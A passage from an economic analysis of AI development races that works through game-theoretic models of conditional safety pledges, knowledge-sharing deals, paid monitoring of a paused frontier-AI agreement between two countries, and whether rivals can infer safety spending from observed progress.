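Developers that sign and keep the agreement work unsafely when their rival declines, so a signer that meets a decliner no longer loses the race. Both are fast and take the same risk, and each gets 75(1 − r) per round, ignoring sales. Two decliners also get 75(1 − r) each, while two signers get 50 each. Signing therefore does better than declining when 50 is more than 75(1 − r), which means r is above one third. With the conditional pledge, safety spreads once r exceeds 0.33 instead of 0.78, and 0.33 is exactly where safety becomes better for both developers.

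This holds only if no developer signs the pledge and then cheats. A developer that cheats unpunished gets the same 150(1 − r) that unsafe developers got from safe ones before, and the threshold goes back to 0.78. The pledge therefore needs a sanction for developers that lie, because the condition only deals with those that openly refuse.

How well punishment by a rival works depends on how much it slows the punisher. In one of Han and colleagues' cases, punishing cuts the cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The cheat then moves 0.5 steps per round and the punisher 0.7, so the punisher overtakes within three rounds and wins the prize. In another case, punishing cuts both speeds by 1. The punisher stops, and the cheat still wins, though it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67. By the same arithmetic as before, honest signers then prevail over cheats only if r is above about 0.60.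 Han and colleagues also find that cheats can persist when punishment is inefficient. They suggest publicly damaging a cheat's reputation as one effective penalty.

An institution can punish without falling behind in the race. Han and colleagues mention the European Union and the United Nations as possible enforcers, and find results much like those for rivals who can punish with little loss to themselves. A weaker institutional sanction does less to encourage safety when r lies between the two thresholds. Punishment by rivals suits a race in which each can hurt the other with little loss to itself and knows when the other has cheated. An institution is the better choice when punishing would make a developer fall behind, but it needs authority over all the competitors, who may be in different countries.

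Han and colleagues argue that punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer has signed a pledge, would often discourage risks worth taking. At r = 0.1, for instance, two unsafe developers expect 67.5 per round each, while two safe ones expect 50. If punishment applies to everyone and does little harm to the punisher, safe developers that punish take over even though the risk is worth taking, because an unsafe developer loses every race against them. If punishment applies only to signatories, developers decline to sign and take the risk openly.

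A regulator that knew the risk, r, could punish unsafe work only where it was harmful. But early in a technology's life nobody knows r well, and by the time people do, the technology may be hard to control. The voluntary system doesn't need a regulator to estimate r, because developers' own choices separate the harmful cases from the rest. If a regulator is confident that r is well above one third, it has less reason to allow refusals to commit, and punishing unsafe work by any developer is more direct.

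The argument for letting developers decline assumes, like Han and colleagues' earlier work, that a disaster harms only developers. If it also harmed the public, some of the risk-taking that Han and colleagues want to protect would be worth preventing, but developers would have no reason to sign an agreement that prevented it. The model also assumes that there are only two developers and that they always discover cheating in the next round. With more developers, a bilateral agreement would not restrain those outside it. Han and colleagues leave agreements among many developers to future work.

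### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leading developer can also offer something its rival wants. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models two states competing to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research along the way brings useful discoveries but also causes accidents that hurt both states. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up research into the most dangerous technology.

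Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the laggard stays a constant distance behind without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on. The leader gains a safe route to the breakthrough, and both benefit from fewer accidents.

Paying the laggard to stay out might seem simpler for the leader, but such a deal can unravel from the end back to the beginning. The laggard falls further behind with every payment, until it could no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rejoin the race just before the payments stopped, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

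Stafford and Trager find that when the prize is large and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, a leader and a laggard can make a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is nearly level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race.

The agreement can survive even if one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that researches in secret must pay for the research and risk an accident that would expose it, for what may be a small chance of winning. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. This deal may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is withholding discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that each arrangement works for some parameter values and fails for others.

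Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives their paper its title, inspects civilian programmes and helps to run them safely. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that, in some studies, states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. Knowledge of AI may be even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts, since a better training method can serve either purpose. The bargain also leaves the leader free to reach the breakthrough, and the model does not include safety spending, so it does not show whether the leader would use the reduced competition to be more careful.

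### Enforcement, withdrawal and weak terms

All these pledges raise the question of who would enforce them. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 1.125 per period by secretly breaking a full matching pledge. To deter this, a fine must exceed 1.125 if every breach is detected, and 4.5 if only one in four is. Companies under the same legal system could write a contract that a court would enforce, and Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could support their safety agreements. But Liu (2014) points out that no authority can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, although matching schemes for global public goods usually assume that players will.

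Guttman (1982) asked why an actor should honour its matching offer once others have contributed. He answered that the actors expect to deal with each other again, and nobody would believe the next offer from one that had reneged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of renewed racing also deters reneging, though at some levels of danger only if detection is quick. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), too, complying is worthwhile only if monitoring is fast enough. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) finds that conditional contributions can be efficient without a central authority in some circumstances.

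If repetition can enforce a pledge, it could also sustain cooperation without one. The pledge adds clarity, because a developer that publishes its conditions tells its rival what would count as a breach and that it is aiming for the careful equilibrium of the repeated game, not the racing one. This benefit is more modest than the folk theorem implies, because the developer again has to trust its rival to some degree.

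A developer may also withdraw its pledge. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a promise to pause when safety measures fell behind, arguing that one company's restraint would not help if its rivals kept advancing. A developer has less reason to withdraw a conditional pledge, since the pledge already allows it to race if its rival does. Withdrawing openly also gains nothing if the rival can respond at once, because both developers then go back to 0.875. A pledge can therefore require at least as much notice of withdrawal as the rival needs to change course.

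This reply is weakest near the end of a race. A developer that expects to win before its rival can react has little to fear from the rival's response, and it could also break a promise to give notice. Qi's model shows how much the rival's ability to respond matters. Two firms choose when to release an AI system that gets better and safer with time, and the first to release takes 70% of the market. Without enforcement, they release at time 0.38, even if they announce later dates. If each can see and punish an early release, they can both wait until 2.40, the date that a firm without competitors would choose.

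The parties might also keep their pledges but set them too low to matter. Liu responds that modest matching rates can still make everyone better off and are more realistic because players commit to less. In the two-developer example, matching at half the full rate leads each developer to spend 1.25, the modest level that could be sustained under slower detection. Developers could start at this rate and raise it as they gained confidence in each other.

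But even full matching leads only to the level of safety that is best for the developers. If each unit of safety spending were worth 1 to the public as well as to each developer, the best level for society would be 3 per developer, but two developers that matched each other perfectly would still spend only 2 each. The same shortfall appears in Qi's example, where the best release date for society is 2.64 but the firms' pledges take them only to 2.40. Qi finds that a regulator could close the gap with a minimum quality standard if it knew where to set the standard.

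## The case for paid monitoring and matched safety research

If one country's restraint depends on another's, someone has to pay to check that both are complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how much checking two rival countries would pay for if they agreed to pause frontier AI development. In the main example, they would pay for enough to sustain the pause for about a year and a half. If they also promised to match each other's safety research, and inspectors could verify that research, the pause could last more than six months longer.

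Gan suggests using the model to test agreements like Plan A, a 2026 proposal under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035, and resume in 2040.

### The agreement game

One country leads the other by six months. Under the agreement, both stop improving their most capable systems but continue their safety research. Each then either keeps to the pause or secretly advances (a breakout). The table gives a country's payoff before the cost of monitoring.

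| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan assumes that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both countries pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6.

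The leader proposes a monitoring rate, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m in advance and then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. When only one advances, monitoring exposes it at a rate of m findings per month, and findings are always public and correct.

A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, the time a compliant country has before the breakout becomes decisive. The compliant country would then resume development, since doing so gives both countries 1.0 and waiting would give it only 0.6.

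### How much monitoring deters, and how much is worth buying

If the response window is w months, a breakout escapes detection for that long with probability exp(−mw). A country that cheats on a compliant rival gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it doesn't. Complying is at least as good when

1.0 + 2.2 exp(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least

ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

The countries also have to prefer the agreement, after paying for monitoring, to the race they would have without it. That requires 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m can be at most

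(2.5 − 1.0)/27 = 0.0556.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader, and Gan assumes that the leader's breakout would take as long to become decisive. Deterrence therefore requires 0.0319 findings per month. This lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing.

At this rate, monitoring would take about 31 months on average to expose a breakout, so it has only a 32% chance of doing so in time. That is enough to deter cheating in the model, because a cheat would gain 0.7 if it escaped and lose 1.5 if it did not. But a country that broke out anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued control more than the model assumes, would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% would require 0.19 findings per month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from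 cooperating. The agreement therefore gives much less protection against countries that do not weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes.

The minimum rate needed for deterrence rises as the window shortens, but the maximum rate the countries will pay for stays the same. The two are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, deterrence costs the countries more than cooperation is worth to them.

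### Why time runs out

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. These figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. To fit these figures, Gan has to assume that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

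The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks out in month 24 therefore starts from the same capability as in month 0, but with four times the research capacity.

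| Month of the pause | Follower's response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but they would rather race than pay for deterrence.

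Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement going through month 31.8. By then, less of the planned 36-month pause remains than the follower would need to catch up. Doubling the cost raises the necessary window to 13.8 months, so the agreement cannot start. The agreement also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to resume development after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

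A shorter pause would avoid the problem, because a follower that broke out could not catch up before the leader was due to resume. The catch-up times imply that a planned 25-month pause could hold throughout, since only about six months would remain when monitoring stopped being worth its cost in month 18.9. The follower could still narrow the gap in those months, but the game does not include that gain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also recommends beginning with a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming, but warns that developers who were confident the limits would lapse could spend the last months preparing to speed up.

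A longer pause, such as the five years in Plan A, would need another way to keep the window open, possibly a cap on compute. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so if the agreement also froze compute, a breakout would take as long in month 30 as in month 1.

The online essay *AI breakout time* (2026) goes further and proposes setting the limits according to how long a breakout would take, as the Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years, so that even a badly mistaken estimate would probably leave one year. If the time shortened, the body overseeing the pause could lower the number of chips allowed or order the most capable models destroyed. By Gan's formula, a two-year window would halve the monitoring needed at the start.

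*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, defends letting compute grow. It argues that developers with plenty of compute can use safer methods that require more of it, and that compute is easier to keep out of secret projects than algorithms are. The drawback, which the essay calls "dry tinder", is that a race that broke out after years of construction would be faster and more dangerous. Plan A's remedy is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy its own data centres if the agreement collapsed but could not easily defend them from its rival.

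Growing compute may also make monitoring more expensive. The essay notes that inspectors have to account for a larger share of all compute as the total grows to rule out a secret project of a given size. Gan keeps the cost at 27 throughout, so the agreement might fail before month 18.9.

Even freezing compute might not be enough, because the compute needed to build a dangerous system may fall. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that more actors could then violate an agreement, until enforcement reached a "breaking point" and stopped working. In a two-country pause, better algorithms would also help a secret programme catch up.

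### Adding matched safety research

In the main example, the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. Gan considers adding a term to the agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. Inspectors would verify this along with the pause. This term sets the amount of research, whereas a matching pledge sets a rate at which each side adds to the other's.

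Matched research benefits both countries because a catastrophe caused by either would harm both. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The cut is 39% for a 24-month pause and 22% for a 12-month pause. Gan then applies the 32% cut to the game's 10% chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint, which lowers it to 6.8%.

The lower risk raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. The other payoffs stay the same because the term lapses if either country breaks out.

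Cheating then becomes less attractive, because a cheat stands to gain 0.6 instead of 0.7 and to lose 1.6 instead of 1.5. A 27% chance of detection is now enough to deter it, down from 32%. Monitoring also becomes more valuable, worth up to 1.6 to each country.

As a result, the countries need a response window of only 5.44 months instead of 6.89. Matched research doesn't slow the shrinking of the window, but the follower's catch-up time doesn't fall to 5.44 months until month 25.5. Each further percentage point cut from the risk of catastrophe adds about two months.

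Verifying the safety research would add to the price of monitoring. If that price rose 27%, from 27 to 34.2, the extension would disappear and the agreement would again end in month 18.9. If the price rose 10%, the agreement would last until about month 23. Gan expects the added cost to be small if the same inspections can cover both the pause and the research.

AI Futures Project describes one way this might work for American companies. Each would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the results and nearly all the code. Regulators would not have to decide whether each project counted as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But while the rule would guarantee a minimum amount of compute, companies would have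 little reason to do good safety research with it, since competitors could use that too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* raises this problem and suggests large subsidies for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended.

Matched research matters more if the follower has longer to cause a catastrophe. The main example assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top experts in every field. When Gan doubles this to 36 months, a 36-month pause leaves a 10.3% risk, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the follower's less careful programme. Matched research cuts the risk to 1.5% and extends the agreement from month 19.1 to month 31.7, by which point too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed.

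Gan's calculation does not address two weaknesses in the case for matched research. Countries in the game can only pause or advance, so neither can pause while secretly doing less safety research than it promised. The follower also pays nothing for the extra research, although its compute and staff could be earning money elsewhere. The matched-research term is worth only about 0.1 to the follower, and if the research cost more than that, the follower would be better off without the term and have a reason to skimp. The game therefore does not show how much monitoring a promise about safety spending would need.

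The other weakness is Gan's assumption that matched research makes only mutual restraint safer. Safety knowledge accumulates in the underlying model and protects later systems, so a country that broke out after two years of matched research would take that knowledge with it. This would make both a breakout and a race less dangerous, and therefore more attractive. Under the game's formulas, the extension would disappear if matched research cut the risks in those two cases by only about 9%, compared with 32% under mutual restraint. Knowledge gained before a breakout could plausibly have an effect of that size.

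### Closely matched rivals

The result also depends on how far apart the countries are. The table shows how long the agreement lasts under other assumptions, with monitoring at its original price and no matched research.

| Assumption | Last month of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 61% of its initial progress from the leader, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader | 2.5 |
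| Follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never starts |
| Countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never starts |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

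A follower that depends less on the leader keeps more of its speed when the leader stops. If it had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, however, a window of 3.45 months would be long enough, so such an agreement could at least begin.

Between equals, such as two companies with similar models, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout, so an agreement is possible only if a cheater needs a substantial lead to benefit.

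The last two rows concern what each country expects from a race. A follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from mutual restraint, so it is more tempted to break out.

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, close to the six months in the main example. The share of China's progress that depends on American models is less certain. The 81% figure is the value that makes the model match the estimated catch-up time, not a measurement.

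Overtaking the leader might not be decisive even when the follower starts six months behind. If the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen position. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses experts in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader resumed.

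### How dangerous the race is

The threat to resume development depends on the race being dangerous, but not too dangerous. The game's 40% chance of catastrophe in a race is meant to represent how governments see the stakes. But in the scenario that supplies Gan's other inputs, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. In Gan's simulation of two countries racing, the chance of catastrophe is 80%.

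At 80% risk, a leader that resumed development would have only a 20% chance of surviving to hold its half of control, which is worth 2. The expected gain of 0.4 is less than the 0.6 it would save by continuing to wait. The leader would therefore not resume development in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter one.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring price, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. The countries would still need a way to get through the first six months without a credible threat.

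If full-speed development carried only a 25% risk, the leader would be willing to resume from the start. But restraint would bring less benefit, and monitoring would be worth its price only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 at half the price.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, great danger gives a leader reason to slow down by itself, whereas in Gan's game it gives the leader reason to wait while its rival advances.

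In the simulations, the benefit of a pause also depends on how the danger ends. With a 24-month mutual pause, the risk of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can stop the danger from both programmes, but 79% if the follower's programme remains dangerous until it gets there too.

### What monitoring costs and what it can find

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is also illustrative. At 27 per unit, a country pays 0.86 for monitoring at the start of the pause, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on development in a race. Inspecting data centres seems likely to cost much less than building frontier AI. If monitoring cost a tenth of the assumed price, a window of about three weeks would be enough.

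Practical estimates are still rough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that equipment to record a chip's power use or its communication with other chips could be somewhat expensive and take months to years to mass-produce, though it probably needs no major new technology. Giving international inspectors access to code is generally extremely costly, but less so if the access is temporary. If the equipment arrived after compute had already grown for a year or two, the countries would have a shorter window from the start. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this risk can make agreement harder even as monitoring improves.

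In Gan's game, every secret programme is also equally easy to find. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the plan's open problems, a commenter quotes its authors' estimate that a well-run Chinese project could begin with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Such a project would probably advance more slowly than the full programme in the game, giving the leader more time to respond, but monitoring would also be less likely to find it.

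The game also leaves out agreements that collapse openly. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a chance of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force a response. These are personal estimates, but they suggest that detecting breakouts would solve only part of the problem.

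Even when monitoring is affordable and the threat to resume is credible, the countries may still race. Mutual advancement remains an equilibrium after both accept the agreement, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Each would then get a payoff of 0.14 after paying for monitoring, compared with 1.0 if they had never signed.

Gan finds that both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring rate that deters a breakout, 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, a country certain that its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating, so any doubt makes cheating the better choice. At 0.045 findings per month, a country at the start of the pause would comply if it thought its rival more than about 52% likely to comply, but each country's payoff from a successful agreement would fall from 1.64 to about 1.29.

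## Whether seeing progress can stand in for seeing safety spending

Inspectors in *Agreements Have a Clock* never accuse an innocent country, but a developer that judges its rival only by the rival's progress could. If the rival speeds up, it may have cut its safety spending, but it may also have bought more computing power, hired better researchers or been lucky. The developer has to guess, and a wrong guess either leaves cheating unpunished or starts a race with an honest rival.

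### Why fast progress is hard to interpret

In some models, a developer can learn everything it needs to know about its rival's conduct from the rival's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only their speed, because safety research advances by itself. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, players could have worked out each of their rival's moves from the rival's position alone, because safe and unsafe moves always covered different distances.

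The link between a lab's progress and its safety spending may be much weaker in practice, judging by Gan's model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its pace depends on the compute it gives to capability research and on how much its existing models help with that research. A lab could therefore shift compute from safety to customers without changing its pace.

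Even a lab that moved its whole safety budget into capability research would be hard to detect from its progress. Gan's labs start with 50% of their compute in capability research and 5% in safety, and pace rises with the square root of research compute. Raising the research share from 50% to 55% therefore makes a lab about 5% faster. Growth in compute alone produces the same speedup in less than a month. By Gan's formula, the lab would finish an 18-month development period about two weeks early.

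Under Gan's assumed parameters, such a cut would greatly raise the danger while barely affecting progress. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so a lab that stopped its safety research would learn at half the usual rate. By the end of the period, the hazard at a given level of capability would be more than twice as high. A cut is easier to notice when the safety budget is large. A lab that moved 25% of its compute from safety to capability research would speed up by about 22%.

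Slower progress may even be a sign of reduced safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that a developer loses little by committing to a constant rule for dividing compute if safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, cutting safety work could slow the developer down, and a rival watching for a sudden speedup could miss the cut.

### How a punishment can start with nobody guilty

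Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe firms that agree to restrict their output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm goes back to the output it would choose without a cartel, and after a fixed number of periods they all resume cooperating. In equilibrium, no firm cheats, so all the firms know that weak demand causes every price war.

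They take part anyway, because a firm cannot gain by restricting its output alone. They would all be better off that time if they ignored the low price together, but if firms expected low prices to be ignored, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse.

AI developers might find this harder to accept. Two rivals would both know that a lucky research result had started the race, and they would be tempted to talk it over and carry on as before. But a developer that expected forgiveness could cut its safety spending and blame luck. A false alarm would also do more harm than in a cartel, because a price war at least benefits customers, whereas a race exposes the public to more dangerous systems.

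### What false alarms cost the two developers

In the earlier two-developer example, each developer earns 2 per period if both keep a pledge to spend 2 on safety, and 0.875 if they race. A developer that secretly cuts its spending to 0.5 earns 3.125 while the other keeps the pledge. Suppose neither can see the other's spending or infer it from its own earnings, and each sees only whether the other's progress looks fast. A developer's progress looks fast with probability 0.2 if it keeps its pledge and 0.7 if it cuts safety, and both race forever once either's progress looks fast.

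If both keep their pledges, the chance that neither looks fast in a given period is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The other 36% of the time, a false alarm ends cooperation for good, so cooperation lasts less than three periods on average. If one cheats, the chance of an alarm rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 76%.

Let u be the chance of an alarm when both keep the pledge, v the chance when one cheats, and d the discount factor. Write T for the payoff from cheating, C for cooperating and P for racing. Cheating gains T − C at once but raises the chance of an alarm by v − u. An alarm destroys the remaining cooperation, which is worth (C − P)/(1 − d(1 − u)) because it survives each period with probability 1 − u. Keeping the pledge is at least as good as cheating when

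d(v − u)(C − P)/(1 − d(1 − u)) ≥ T − C.

In the example, C − P and T − C are both 1.125, so the condition becomes

d ≥ 1/(1 − 2u + v).

When developers see spending exactly, u is 0 and v is 1, and cooperation needs a discount factor of only 0.5. When they see only progress, it needs about 0.96. No discount factor is high enough unless cheating more than doubles the chance of an alarm, which here requires a developer that cheats to look fast more than 65% of the time. If cutting safety spending raised the chance of looking fast only from 20% to 25%, the threat of racing could not deter developers from cheating.

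Cooperation is also worth much less. At a discount factor of 0.97, the developers earn a discounted average of 0.96 per period, barely more than they would get by racing from the start. They would earn 2 if they could see each other's spending.

A permanent race is longer than necessary. At 0.97, a race of 49 periods would still deter cheating, but it raises the average payoff only to 0.99. Greater patience cannot improve on this, because for any given alarm the payoff can never exceed

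C − (T − C)/(v/u − 1).

Deterrence harms honest developers each time there is a false alarm. The ratio v/u, which is how many times more often the alarm goes off when someone has cheated than when no one has, determines how large this harm is.

Detecting bad conduct more accurately therefore helps more than punishing it more mildly. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that firms in Green and Porter's model can reach the best symmetric outcome with only two levels of output, switching between them according to the price. They extended the theory to repeated games more generally in 1990. In a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that punishing more often but more mildly usually loses efficiency, because a trigger that goes off more often is worse at telling good conduct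 from bad.

The developers could do this by racing only when both look fast in the same period. That would cut false alarms from 36% to 4%. If one developer cheated, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 14%, but this is 3.5 times the false-alarm rate, compared with 2.1 times before. A race of 24 periods would then be enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff would rise to 1.55.

A less ambitious pledge would help too. Green and Porter note that firms in their model accept lower profits in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. If the developers pledged 1.25 each, cheating would gain only 0.28 per period. Even if this smaller cut in safety spending raised the chance of looking fast only from 0.2 to 0.45, cooperation would need a discount factor of just 0.81, and a five-period race would be long enough to deter cheating.

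The table compares these arrangements, along with an audit of spending that wrongly flags an honest developer 5% of the time and catches a cheating one 90% of the time.

| What the developers watch | Pledge | What starts a race | Lowest discount factor that works | Length of race at d = 0.97 | Payoff per period at d = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 2 | Either looks fast | 0.96 | Permanent | 0.96 |
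| Progress | 2 | Either looks fast | 0.96 | 49 periods | 0.99 |
| Progress | 2 | Both look fast | 0.94 | 24 periods | 1.55 |
| Progress | 1.25 | Either looks fast | 0.81 | 5 periods | 1.19 |
| Spending, by imperfect audit | 2 | Either fails the audit | 0.58 | 2 periods | 1.82 |
| Spending, exactly | 2 | Either cuts safety | 0.50 | Never happens | 2 |

Even a fallible audit of spending does much better than any of the arrangements based on progress.

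Developers have one advantage over Green and Porter's firms. Those firms cannot tell from a low market price who overproduced, so the whole cartel has to suffer, but developers can see whose progress looked fast, and that developer could pay its rival a fine. Cheating raises the chance of paying by 0.5, so a fine of 2.25 would deter it. Between honest developers the fines would cancel out on average, leaving each with 2 per period. But each would have to pay in one period out of five despite knowing that it had done nothing wrong.

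Developers could also wait for more evidence before responding. Over ten periods, an honest developer would have only a 3% chance of looking fast at least five times, compared with 95% for one that cut safety throughout. But a cheat would then have ten periods to profit before any response, as with a long detection lag. It could also cut safety in only half of the periods, which would lower its chance of looking fast at least five times to about half.

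### Whether noise ruins a visible commitment

A developer might instead try to influence its rival with one visible act of restraint. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a company commits to caution. But Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the first player's choice can remove the benefit of moving first.

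The table gives an example, with company 1's payoff first in each pair. Company 1 chooses first.

| | Company 2 slows down | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Company 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

If company 2 can see company 1's choice perfectly, it slows down when company 1 is cautious and races when company 1 races. Company 1 gets 3 from caution and 2 from racing, so it chooses caution.

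Now suppose company 2's observation is wrong 1% of the time. If company 2 is certain that company 1 will be cautious, it will dismiss any sign of racing as an error and slow down anyway. Company 1 can then race without provoking a response and get a payoff of 4, so company 2 was wrong to be certain. If neither company randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to race, as it would be if company 2 could see nothing.

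A reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, shows that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomize, and its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, company 1 is cautious 99% of the time. Company 2 slows down whenever it observes caution, and about half the time when it observes racing. Company 1's expected payoff is 2.99, almost the full 3. Because company 1 occasionally races, company 2 has a reason to respond to what it observes. The reply also gives a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects this one.

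Experimental evidence favours the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different level of accuracy in the second player's observation of the first. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's result. So small errors in observation probably do not destroy the value of a commitment, but this conclusion does not extend to errors as large as those in the progress example.

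The cost of observation can cause similar trouble. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that if the second player must pay even a little to observe the first, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could observe nothing. A player that already expects its rival to be cautious has no reason to pay to check, so the rival has no reason to be cautious. But *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that when the second player in a contest can choose how accurately to observe, an equilibrium with randomization fully preserves the value of commitment. Developers can also avoid the problem by paying for inspections before anyone acts, as the countries do in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

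### Spending that rivals can see but cannot judge

A developer that can see a rival's safety budget still cannot tell what the money achieves. Suppose both developers have pledged to spend 2, and auditors confirm every payment but cannot judge the work. A developer could do 0.5 of real safety work and spend the other 1.5 on something else. If it wasted the 1.5, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0.5, so it has no reason to waste the money deliberately. But if it relabelled capability research as safety research, it would earn the full 3.125 from cheating and still pass every audit.

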